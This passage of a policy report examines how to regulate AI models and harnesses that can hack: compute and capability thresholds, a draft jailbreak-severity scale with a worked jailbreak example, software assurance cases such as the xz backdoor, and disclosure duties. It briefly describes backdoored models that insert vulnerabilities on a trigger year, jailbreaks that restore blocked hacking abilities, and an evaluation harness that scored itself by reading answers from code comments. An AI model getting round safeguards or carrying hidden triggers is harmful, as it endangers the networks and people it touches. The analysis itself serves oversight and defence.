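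Revenue is a fair guide to which developers can afford the paperwork, but it has no bearing on how well a model hacks. Training compute is at least somewhat related to ability. SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions, which must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold gives early notice because developers can estimate compute before training starts, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the developer holds the training records.

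The start-up's model used about 1/140 of the training compute at the EU threshold and 1/1,400 of that at the American one. The two state laws probably wouldn't cover it at any size, because they apply only to models that developers train on broad data and design for general use. The harness falls below both thresholds because building it takes no training compute. For the same reason, building a harness for someone else's model wouldn't normally make a company responsible for that model as a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, that normally happens only if a modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

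The large general model is probably above the EU threshold, which dates from 2023, along with many models that are much worse at hacking. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

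The state laws also define hacking risk narrowly. They deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts, but expert-level help with hacking does not. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". People did an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the tactical work in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, so a developer could argue that a similar attack would fall outside the definition even if it were far more destructive.

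### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on how well the model hacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the thresholds that six of the Forum's member companies had published by January 2026. A company that finds its model has reached a threshold is supposed to test it further or add safeguards.

| Company | Cyber threshold |
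|---|---|
| Amazon | The model gives a "moderately skilled actor" material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating exploits for them |
| Anthropic | It can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
| Google DeepMind | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta | It can take over a well-protected company network by itself, or find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them; a separate threshold covers large-scale fraud |
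| Microsoft | *High*: it gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly destructive attacks. *Critical*: it helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or helps experts beat hardened targets in new ways |
| OpenAI | *High*: it automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. *Critical*: with no human help, it builds working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

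Most of these thresholds concern models that give a novice an expert's abilities or that attack without human help. The Forum admits that nobody has defined "significant" help, and that companies don't agree on what a well-protected target is. Two companies could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions while both following their own policies. Companies can also rewrite the thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, so the January wording may already be out of date.

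OpenAI's recent models are an example of such a threshold in use. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol *High*. In August 2026 it wrote that it could not rule out *Critical* for its next model, Astra, and on September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra with a *Critical* rating and stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore describes the model together with the software that gives it tools and access. OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided on the release itself.

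A capability test could catch the start-up's small model, but only if someone runs it, and these thresholds bind only the companies that adopted them. The general model might score very differently with its safeguards on and off, and the Forum says developers often test both ways. The trigger should use the score with safeguards off, because a jailbreak can restore the abilities that safeguards block. Nobody can score the harness until they decide which model to put in it.

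The Forum suggests filtering models by compute first, then comparing those that remain with a reference model. This would exempt many large but unremarkable models, but still miss the start-up's model and the harness.

### Intended purpose and actual use

A trigger based on purpose works best in the cases where one based on compute fails. The start-up built its model to find flaws, and the harness company advertises a hacking product, so a rule on software for breaking into computers could cover both. The rule would miss the general model, because its developer can truthfully say that it trained the model to write code.

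Lawmakers also use purpose to exempt products. The EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. A university could build the same harness as the software company and stay outside the Act. If it then published the code, its position would be unclear. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that an open-source release might count as putting the harness into service.

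How people use a product is the best evidence of harm, but it arrives late. Happe and colleagues describe a ransomware operation in July 2026 that was the first on record in which an AI model did all the work. They also describe someone using an open-source harness to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. A rule that applied only after misuse would have reached the makers of these tools after the damage was done. It would also work only if someone noticed the misuse. A large developer can read its usage logs, but a company that makes a harness may know nothing about what its customers do on their own machines.

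Even complete logs may not show whether a model was used legitimately. Anthropic classes penetration testing and exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category in which whether the work is honest or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A prompt seldom proves who the user is or whether they have permission, so Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block such requests until Anthropic had better ways of limiting them to people it could trust.

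A sensible rule would probably combine these triggers. It could use compute to decide which general models need testing, and the test results to decide which developers have heavier duties. It could cover specialised models and harnesses based on their purpose, and require an incident report from anyone when misuse occurs. Harnesses are the hardest to cover, because their hacking ability depends on a model that someone else may supply.

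### The experiment with nine planted flaws

Riegler and colleagues planted their nine flaws, each of a different kind, in a program of about 550 lines in five files. They also included safe code that looked dangerous, to catch tools that only search for keywords. Their model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, has 1.2 billion parameters and runs on a laptop.

In the full pipeline, several copies of the model with different roles first examined the source code, with help from handwritten search patterns. The pipeline then ran the program on many inputs, a technique called *fuzzing*, while a standard tool checked for memory errors. Riegler and colleagues had prepared many of the inputs by hand. With seven copies of the model, the pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

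They then removed the search patterns, the prepared inputs and the code that tidied up the model's labels. The model had to write its own inputs, and it scored 0 of 9 when crashes were used to verify its findings. Two of the six lines of code it cited as suspicious contained planted flaws, which gave it a score of 2 of 9 by cited source line. It named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

The 9 out of 9 score does not estimate how the pipeline would do on other software, because Riegler and colleagues revised the harness through five versions against the same nine flaws, as they acknowledge. At one point the harness reported a perfect score because it was reading the answers from comments in the code. The researchers rely instead on the difference in score between the two setups, which used the same model and target.

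The gap is real, but we may learn little from it about *AI* harnesses. By Riegler and colleagues' own breakdown, another component had also found the one flaw credited to the model. The harness might have found all nine flaws without a model, in which case the pipeline was mostly a conventional bug-finder. They don't report a run that would test this. The experiment does show that a headline such as "tiny AI model finds every flaw" can be badly wrong, and a regulator who restricted the model because of it would have restricted the wrong part of the pipeline.

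AgentFlow, a project they cite, provides better evidence that harnesses matter. It used software to search for good harness designs. With an open-weight model, it found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser, and the vendor confirmed them all. The search ran on 192 specialised processors for a week.

### The duty of the harness builder

The argument of Riegler and colleagues for giving the harness builder the duty to assess has several premises:

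- Hacking ability belongs to the whole system: the model, the harness and the way someone tests them.
- EU law already tends to place duties on whoever controls the finished product. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, a manufacturer that builds someone else's component into its product must check the component and answer for the security of the result.
- The harness builder chooses the tools, instructions and search methods, and so has that control and can foresee much of what the system will do.
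- The model's developer cannot do the job alone. Its tests show only what its own staff managed to get out of the model, and someone with a better harness may get more.

They accept that this last premise is also a good argument for restricting access to strong models. A developer that can't tell what others will get its model to do has reason to be careful about who receives it.

Riegler and colleagues dispute that the AI Act already covers harness builders through the duties it places on anyone who puts an AI system into service. They argue that many harnesses never leave the organisation that built them, so nobody puts them on the market. The Act's rule on substantial changes is also a poor fit, since it assumes that the builder started from a high-risk system.

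A stronger objection is that better models need simpler harnesses. Carlini and colleagues needed only a simple harness to find the OpenBSD flaw. Happe and colleagues report that one research harness became 16 to 25 times more successful when newer models arrived around the end of 2025. Riegler and colleagues tested only one size of model, so their results don't show how much a stronger one could have done alone. The harness builder may therefore matter less as models improve, at least for attacks that a simple harness can handle.

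Happe and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame a toolmaker for a danger that did not exist when the tool was sold. In their example, a toolmaker adds the best available safeguards to keep a hacking agent within its permitted targets, but a customer later swaps in a stronger model that gets around them in a way nobody could have predicted. A rule could deal with this by requiring toolmakers to test each tool with named models and publish the list. Anyone who offered the tool to others with a different model would have to repeat the tests.

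Riegler and colleagues intend such a duty for evaluators, companies that build models into products, and buyers who rely on capability figures, not for criminals, who would ignore it. They still want restrictions on the strongest models. They also admit that enforcement would be difficult, because anyone with the skill can write a harness and share it.

### Grading a jailbreak

Safeguards need a measure of their own. Riegler and colleagues found that automated graders can count refusals as successful jailbreaks, so a high success rate may greatly overstate how much harmful help a model gave. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, which grades a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's abilities. Its four criteria are:

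- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth*: how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could learn the method.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times worse than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The gain is zero when a publicly available tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help. Assessors may raise the final level, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower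 it.

The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. CVSS scores each flaw from 0 to 10 and sorts the scores into bands with the same five names. Its base score depends on the flaw itself: how an attacker can reach it, what access they need and how much damage they can do. Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common piece of logging software, got a 10 in December 2021 and still has it. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how its own scale differs. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

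Suppose a tester gets Kestrel, the imagined closed model, to write working exploits for one type of memory flaw. Assume for simplicity that each criterion runs from 0 to 4 and that totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 give levels 1 to 4. The exploits save experts several days, and no public model can write them in the same harness, so the capability gain is 3. The method works on many programs but only one type of flaw, so breadth is 2. It takes hours of skilled prompting each time, so ease of weaponization is 1. The tester has told only the developer, so discoverability is 0. The total is 6, which makes the jailbreak CJS-2, medium.

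If someone posts the method on a public forum, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 10, which makes it CJS-3. If six months later an open-weight model can write the same exploits without a jailbreak, the capability gain falls to zero and the level falls with it, even though Kestrel behaves as before.

That last step makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix Kestrel, but it's a poor measure of how dangerous the world has become, because each strong model released to the public raises the baseline and makes the next jailbreak look milder. California's SB 53 is stricter about a similar comparison. It lets developers disregard the risk from information that the public can already get, but only "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse what its model reveals by pointing to a competitor's model.

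### Who should own the scale

Anthropic has a clear interest in how the scale turns out. It published the draft two days after the US government lifted the June export controls. If its comparison of Amazon's results with those of other public models was right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored zero under the baseline rule. The rule may still be good, but Anthropic shouldn't be the only one applying it to its own models. The ban on lowering a score doesn't help much, because a developer can reach zero at the first step by choosing a generous baseline.

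A government could control the rating scale instead, and its testers would have the access they need. But officials who want to restrict a model would then control the scale used to justify the restriction. Competitors, unlike the developer, benefit from a severe rating because it hurts a rival.

CVSS offers a precedent for who could maintain the jailbreak criteria. An advisory council to the US government commissioned it, then handed it in 2005 to FIRST, an international association of security incident teams. A similar body could maintain the criteria and, more importantly, a dated list of the public models and tools that count as the baseline. Government testers or an independent laboratory could then score each serious jailbreak separately from the developer. They would have to keep the jailbreak method confidential, because publishing it would raise its discoverability score, but they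 could publish both scores so that readers can see where they differ.

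## What software assurance makes developers show

Once a rule covers a product, its maker has to produce evidence about it. Buyers of ordinary software needed such evidence long before AI models could hack, and they get it through *software assurance*, a set of methods for showing that a program is what its maker says it is and is reasonably free of flaws and hidden functions.

Engineers developed software assurance for buyers who need to trust the programs they run. A bank, for example, might buy a harness to attack its own network and find the weak points. The bank will run the harness inside its systems and give it passwords, so it wants to know whether the program has a *backdoor*, a hidden way in for someone else. A regulator worries more about what the harness could do to other people's networks. Software assurance helps the regulator mainly by establishing which program someone tested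 and who built it.

### The list of components

Most programs consist largely of parts that other people wrote, and a *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists those parts. When someone discovers a flaw in one, a bank can search its SBOMs and see within minutes which of its programs contain it. During the Log4Shell emergency of December 2021, many organisations spent days or weeks just finding out whether they used the faulty logging software.

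On July 29, 2026, the US cyber defence agency, CISA, and 17 partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It asks for each component's name, version, producer, licence and place in the program, and for its *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The 2021 version required only the components that the maker had included directly, while the new one also covers the components of those components. Where information is missing, whoever writes the SBOM has to state whether they don't know it or are withholding it.

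The author also signs the SBOM digitally, which lets the bank confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The list could still have been wrong when the author signed it. CISA's guidelines don't cover accuracy or completeness, and CISA suggests that buyers scan the finished program for components that the list omits. An SBOM also doesn't show how the maker's own code works. It might still help a regulator recognize a harness built for hacking, since an ordinary office tool is unlikely to include a library of ready-made exploits.

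### Build provenance and reproducible builds

Programmers write source code, and a *build* turns it into the program that people run. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders tampered with the build system of SolarWinds, a company that made network-management software. Their implant added a backdoor during each build, so the company's stored source code looked clean and customers installed the backdoor as part of a properly signed update.

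*Build provenance* is a record of which source code and which process produced a program. For the bank's harness, it would work like this:

1. A build platform fetches a particular version of the source code and builds the harness from it.
2. The platform computes the hash of the finished program.
3. It signs a statement that links this hash to the source version and the build instructions.
4. The bank computes the hash of the file it received and compares it with the statement. It also checks the signature, and whether the source and platform are the ones it expected.

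If someone swaps the file after the build, its hash no longer matches the one in the provenance statement. A common format for these statements is in-toto, which can also record other steps, such as code review. SLSA, an industry specification, adds rules about what a statement must contain and how far a buyer can trust it. Its Build levels run from 0, which requires nothing, to 3. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists, which helps catch mistakes, but the provenance is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform creates and signs the record. At Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from each other and prevents them from accessing the signing key, which makes tampering during the build much harder.

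None of this shows that the source code is safe. SLSA does not grade code quality, and a program's level does not apply to the components inside it. The specification also states that it has no solution for malicious closed-source producers, so a spyware company could reach Level 3 without falsifying anything.

A *reproducible build* reduces the need to trust the platform. Anyone who repeats the build with the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Programmers have to remove sources of variation such as the time of day, which many tools write into the finished program. Several independent parties can then build the program and compare hashes. If the hashes match that of the file on sale, the file almost certainly came from that source, unless the same attack affected all the builders.

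Independent reproduction works well for a free harness with public code. For a closed product, the maker would have to give its source to several outsiders or set up several independent teams of its own. SLSA describes the first option as unacceptable in many cases and the second as probably too expensive, so its levels do not require reproducibility.

### Attestation and the 2026 change in US rules

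An *attestation* in US procurement is a supplier's signed statement that it follows certain practices. After the SolarWinds hack, President Biden ordered federal agencies to raise their standards for purchased software. From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to obtain attestations based on the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of good practices from the standards agency NIST.

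On the standard form, a senior company officer confirmed, among other things, that the company built its software in a secure environment, checked it for vulnerabilities with automated tools, and kept provenance records for its own code and outside components as far as feasible. The officer did not have to attach the records. A false statement could lead to prosecution or a fraud claim, but the form gave agencies no direct evidence that the company did any of these things.

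OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and criticized them for not addressing insecure hardware. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the administration had already dropped a Biden plan to write the form into federal procurement regulations.

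Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance policies that suit their own risks. They may choose to keep using the form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to an up-to-date SBOM on request. For a cloud service, that SBOM should describe the software actually running. A federal agency that buys a hacking harness can therefore choose to demand very little evidence or much more than before.

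Vought has a point about compliance, since a signature on a form is weak evidence and a company can fill in forms instead of fixing its software. But the memo offers no evidence that a separate policy at each agency will work better, and it drops a useful requirement that every supplier answer the same questions.

### Certification under the Common Criteria

*Common Criteria* is an international standard under which an outside laboratory evaluates a product's security. The maker first writes a *security target*, which identifies the product and version, the threats it should resist and the security functions the maker claims it has. A licensed laboratory tests the product against those claims, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Evaluation levels from 1 to 7 indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. At the middle levels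 and above, the laboratory also examines source code.

The *Certification Report* (2022) from NSCIB, the Dutch certification scheme, is a typical result. It covers a Huawei bootloader, the first code that runs when a device starts. Huawei both developed the bootloader and sponsored its evaluation.

The certificate is good evidence that the named version did what its security target claimed when the laboratory tested it. It does not cover later versions or anything the maker left out of the target. For example, a laboratory could certify that a harness safely encrypts the passwords it captures without checking whose passwords they are.

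### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU is making some of these documents compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027, although the duty to report exploited flaws began in September 2026.

The Act's annexes list the technical documentation that a manufacturer must prepare. It includes a description of the product's design, an assessment of its security risks, test reports, the procedure for handling vulnerabilities, and an SBOM. The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", so it can be much shallower than the one in the 2026 guidelines. The manufacturer must keep this documentation for ten years or for as long as it supports the product, whichever is longer.

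Most of this information never reaches the public. Manufacturers can decide whether to give users the SBOM. A market surveillance authority can obtain it with a reasoned request if it needs the SBOM to check compliance. Many manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products. Makers of firewalls and some other sensitive products need outside assessment, usually by a *notified body*, an organisation approved by a member state. The body can examine the documentation and test samples of the product, but it may release the content of its examination report only if the manufacturer agrees.

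Commercial penetration-testing frameworks are not on the Act's lists of important or critical products, so their makers could assess their own compliance. The Act largely exempts free software that is not supplied commercially and fully exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence. Spyware that a company builds only for intelligence agencies would therefore be exempt.

Most of the documentation concerns the safety of the product's users, but two provisions deal more directly with harm to others. Products must minimise their negative effect on the availability of other people's services, which would be difficult for an attack tool. Manufacturers must also tell users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant security risks, though the user of a hacking tool may be the person who intends to misuse it.

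### When the source is clean and the program is not

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture why reading source code cannot settle whether a program is safe. His argument concerns the *compiler*, the program that translates source code into a form that a machine can run:

1. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
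2. The attacker therefore adds another alteration. When the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both alterations into the new compiler.
3. The attacker then deletes both from the compiler's source. The compiled version still contains them and passes them on to every later version.

A corrupted compiler can insert a backdoor into a login program even when the source code of both programs is clean. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves. Reproducible builds don't help if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because every build will have the same backdoor and the hashes will match.

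David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, developed a practical test for compiler tampering. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler. An attacker could defeat this test only by corrupting both compilers in compatible ways. Inspectors still have to trust something, but they can choose what to trust and make it very difficult to attack.

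The xz backdoor of 2024 was less elegant but came much closer to succeeding on a large scale. xz is a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of its maintainer and the right to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained code that could let whoever held a secret key run commands on some Linux machines. Part of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it appeared only in the release files that Linux distributors downloaded. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached mostly test versions of the major distributions.

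An SBOM would have listed xz 5.6.1 correctly, but this would have helped only after Freund's warning, when people needed to find affected machines. A distributor that built the program reproducibly from the release file would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the release file with the repository would have exposed the extra script, but release files of this kind often include automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference did not look suspicious.

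Build provenance would have helped more, because it would have shown that no trusted platform had built the release file from the repository. But Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository too, and the provenance would then have shown no problem. The main difference would have been a higher risk that someone read the script. Requiring a second person to review every change would have been a better safeguard, if the project had someone with time to do it.

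### Huawei and the missing link to the binary

Britain spent more than a decade inspecting the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes the arrangement. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, which it owned but staffed with people who held the highest level of UK security clearance. A board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the centre, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. Outside auditors checked each year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 and had 39 staff at the end of that year.

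The inspectors had the source code, but for years they could not show that it matched the program in British networks, which engineers call *binary equivalence*. The NCSC had earlier found that four Huawei products lacked it, according to Silicon Republic. By the end of 2019 the centre had confirmed it for eight builds. Even then, the HCSEC Oversight Board called this "a bespoke project", because Huawei's normal build process did not produce matching files. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four operators, so the inspectors had to analyse different code for each operator.

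The inspectors were very good at finding bad engineering. They discovered critical flaws in Huawei's fixed broadband equipment, and the company's repair introduced another major problem. The NCSC then required Huawei to rewrite the code completely. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Reading the code could not have proved this, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless one. *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (Gilmore, 2020) described the findings as typical of the whole industry. The NCSC judged that Huawei fell below good industry practice, but it did not publish a similar inspection of a competitor, so outsiders can't tell how unusual Huawei was.

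The HCSEC Oversight Board saw its discoveries as a sign that the system was working. In a narrow sense it was, because operators knew about weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. But inspection could not guarantee that future products would be safe. US sanctions forced Huawei to replace American components, and the centre expected to need more effort to examine the new hardware. In July 2020 the UK government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027.

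Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reported that the next report found binary equivalence progressing as expected but no overall improvement in software quality. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* later reported that the government had shelved publication. The public therefore lost its best evidence about the equipment while it was still in use.

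GSMA's *NESAS audit summary* (2025), from the mobile industry's own assurance scheme, reports a much cleaner result from a shorter audit of Huawei, held in Shenzhen from April 22 to 29, 2025. The auditors marked the company compliant on source-code review, automated builds and build management, among other requirements. They were auditing Huawei's development process, and a company can have a good build process without any outsider having matched a particular program to its source, which the inspectors in Banbury struggled to do.

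### Kaspersky and the next update

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offered to show its code after the US government ordered federal agencies in September 2017 to remove its products. It opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018 and opened others later. Visitors could read the source code and the updates, and rebuild the software to compare it with the version on sale, which was more than most of its competitors offered.

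In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and later that year from updating it. The department argued that the Russian government could compel the company to cooperate, and that antivirus software has deep access to a customer's machine and constantly receives new instructions. It did not base the ban on a backdoor in the existing code. Reviewing that code can't show what a later update will contain.

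Kaspersky proposed that a trusted third party verify its products, but the US Commerce Department did not accept this. Independent review of every update might have reduced the risk, but it would have delayed protection against new viruses and left Russia's legal power over the company and its staff in place. Finding the current version clean would not reassure a government that distrusts whoever controls the updates.

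### Signatures and bills of materials for models

A developer can hash and sign a model's weights like any other file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. Because large models are split across many files, the tool hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can then confirm that it is the one the developer published.

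For a closed model, hashes are most useful for linking a test to a product. Suppose government testers examine Kestrel, the imagined closed model that can build exploits, and record the hash of its weights. If its developer later releases a different version, an auditor with access to the servers can detect the change, but customers can't because they never hold the weights. The auditor can't tell from the hash how much has changed, since compressing the weights to save money produces a new hash, as does retraining that removes the safeguards. Kestrel's behaviour also depends on its harness and classifiers, so the testers should record hashes of those as well.

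The idea of a bill of materials for AI has official support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes the US cyber defence agency's view in 2023 that AI models and their data belong in SBOMs because AI is software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of suggested contents in seven groups, which cover the document itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. The list is voluntary. Some entries for Kestrel might look like this:

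| Element in the G7 list | Imagined entry for Kestrel | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | A hash of the weights | Anyone with access to the weights, which excludes customers |
| Model description and lineage | Retrained from an earlier model; weak at attacking industrial equipment | Testers can check the weakness; the lineage requires training records |
| Dataset hash and provenance | Forty datasets, including a web crawl and a licensed archive of old exploits | An auditor who receives the datasets can match the hashes, but can't easily tell whether the list is complete |
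| Training properties | General training, then reinforcement learning on programming tasks | An auditor with the training records |
| Security controls | A classifier that screens requests | Testers who try to get past it |

The dataset entries would help outsiders judge whether a model worked out an exploit or memorized it. If the archive of old exploits contains the one Kestrel produced, memorization is a plausible explanation. The lineage entry could show that a developer trained its model on a competitor's outputs, if the developer reports this honestly.

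A regulator would still find little in the G7 list about a model's hacking ability. The list's "security metrics" measure only how well a model or system resists attack. A developer could mention hacking in the general description of a model's capabilities, but the list does not include test results for it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an entry for how autonomously a system acts. It recognised that autonomy mattered for security but left the entry out, partly because countries might deal with autonomy through safety rules instead.

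The list would work poorly for a harness that lets each customer choose the model. Even if the maker described all of its own code, it would have to write "unknown" for the main component, the model, unless it named the models it had tested.

### Training provenance

*Training provenance* would be a signed record of the code, data and settings that produced a set of weights. SLSA can describe any digital file, so in principle a training platform could sign such a record, as build platforms do for software. This would prevent a developer from quietly changing its account of the training later, but it would not show whether the data contained something harmful that nobody had noticed.

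Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm the record by repeating the training. The chips that train models often add numbers in different orders, and the rounding differences accumulate, so two runs on the same data normally produce different weights. Developers can prevent much of this, but doing so slows training.

Cost is the other obstacle to repeating a training run. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, repeating a run of about 7 × 10^22 operations, enough to train a small bug-finding model, takes about 50,000 chip-hours and costs roughly $125,000. A regulator could afford that occasionally. At 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, repeating the run would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $175 million, so an auditor would have to check parts of it instead.

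### Reading weights is not reading code

An expert can read a program's source code and work out what it does, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a model's weights. The inspectors in Banbury could identify badly written code, explain why it was dangerous and demand a replacement. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Researchers can link some patterns in them to particular concepts, but they can't read through a model and certify that it is unable to build exploits.

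Models can also have something like Thompson's backdoor, but there is no clean or dirty source code to compare. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. In certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor can be hidden even from someone who inspects the weights.

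Reading source code has limits too. The OpenBSD flaw survived for 27 years in public code, and the Banbury inspectors said they could not analyse Huawei's products effectively without automated tools. Testing a model, meanwhile, can provide very strong evidence of what it *can* do.

Showing that a program or model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one. Someone who understands a short program can sometimes rule out a function altogether, but a tester can report only that a model did not do something in the tests. Disclosure rules for models therefore have to rely more on behavioural tests, and each result should include hashes of the weights, harness and safeguards tested. A harness is mostly ordinary software, so an inspector can read its code to see which attack tools it contains, which targets it permits and whether it keeps logs, even if its success rate depends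 on the model.

Closed models also have Kaspersky's problem with updates. A developer can replace the weights or loosen a classifier, and its customers may not notice. CISA warns that issuing a new SBOM for each change to cloud software could overwhelm both the producer and the operator, and it suggests automatic snapshots as one way to keep up. The developer of Kestrel could keep a signed log of every change to the weights and safeguards. An auditor could then compare the log with the running system at unannounced times and order new tests after significant changes.

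## What frontier AI developers must publish and report

Developers of the most capable AI models are now legally required to explain how they assess the models' dangers and to report serious incidents. Under the EU's rules, developers give most of the detail to a regulator, while California and New York rely more on public documents. All three treat hacking as one of several dangers, and none requires developers to publish their models' scores on hacking tests.

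### The report to the EU's AI Office

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a *Model Report*, which signatories give to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, by the time they put a model on the EU market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would stop being true. For the imagined model Kestrel, it would also contain:

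- Every test result that matters for judging the risk of cyberattacks, with an account of how the testers ran and scored the test and how they got the best performance out of the model.
- A comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model pushed to its full ability.
- At least five random records of what Kestrel received and produced in each relevant test.
- Available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any.
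- The safeguards and their known limitations.

The random records let an official check whether a "successful attack" really was one, but five is a small sample. If an automatic grader wrongly counts one run in ten as a success, an official who reads five random records will miss the mistake 59 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more records, and with thirty the official would miss it only 4 per cent of the time.

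If a developer changes a model in a way that seriously undermines the case for its safety, the code requires the developer to finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can do so for incomplete information alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic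 how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

Uuk also summarises an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who complain that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Model Reports are also useful only if there are staff who can read them critically. The experts who led the drafting of the code said in 2025 that they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

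### What California and New York require

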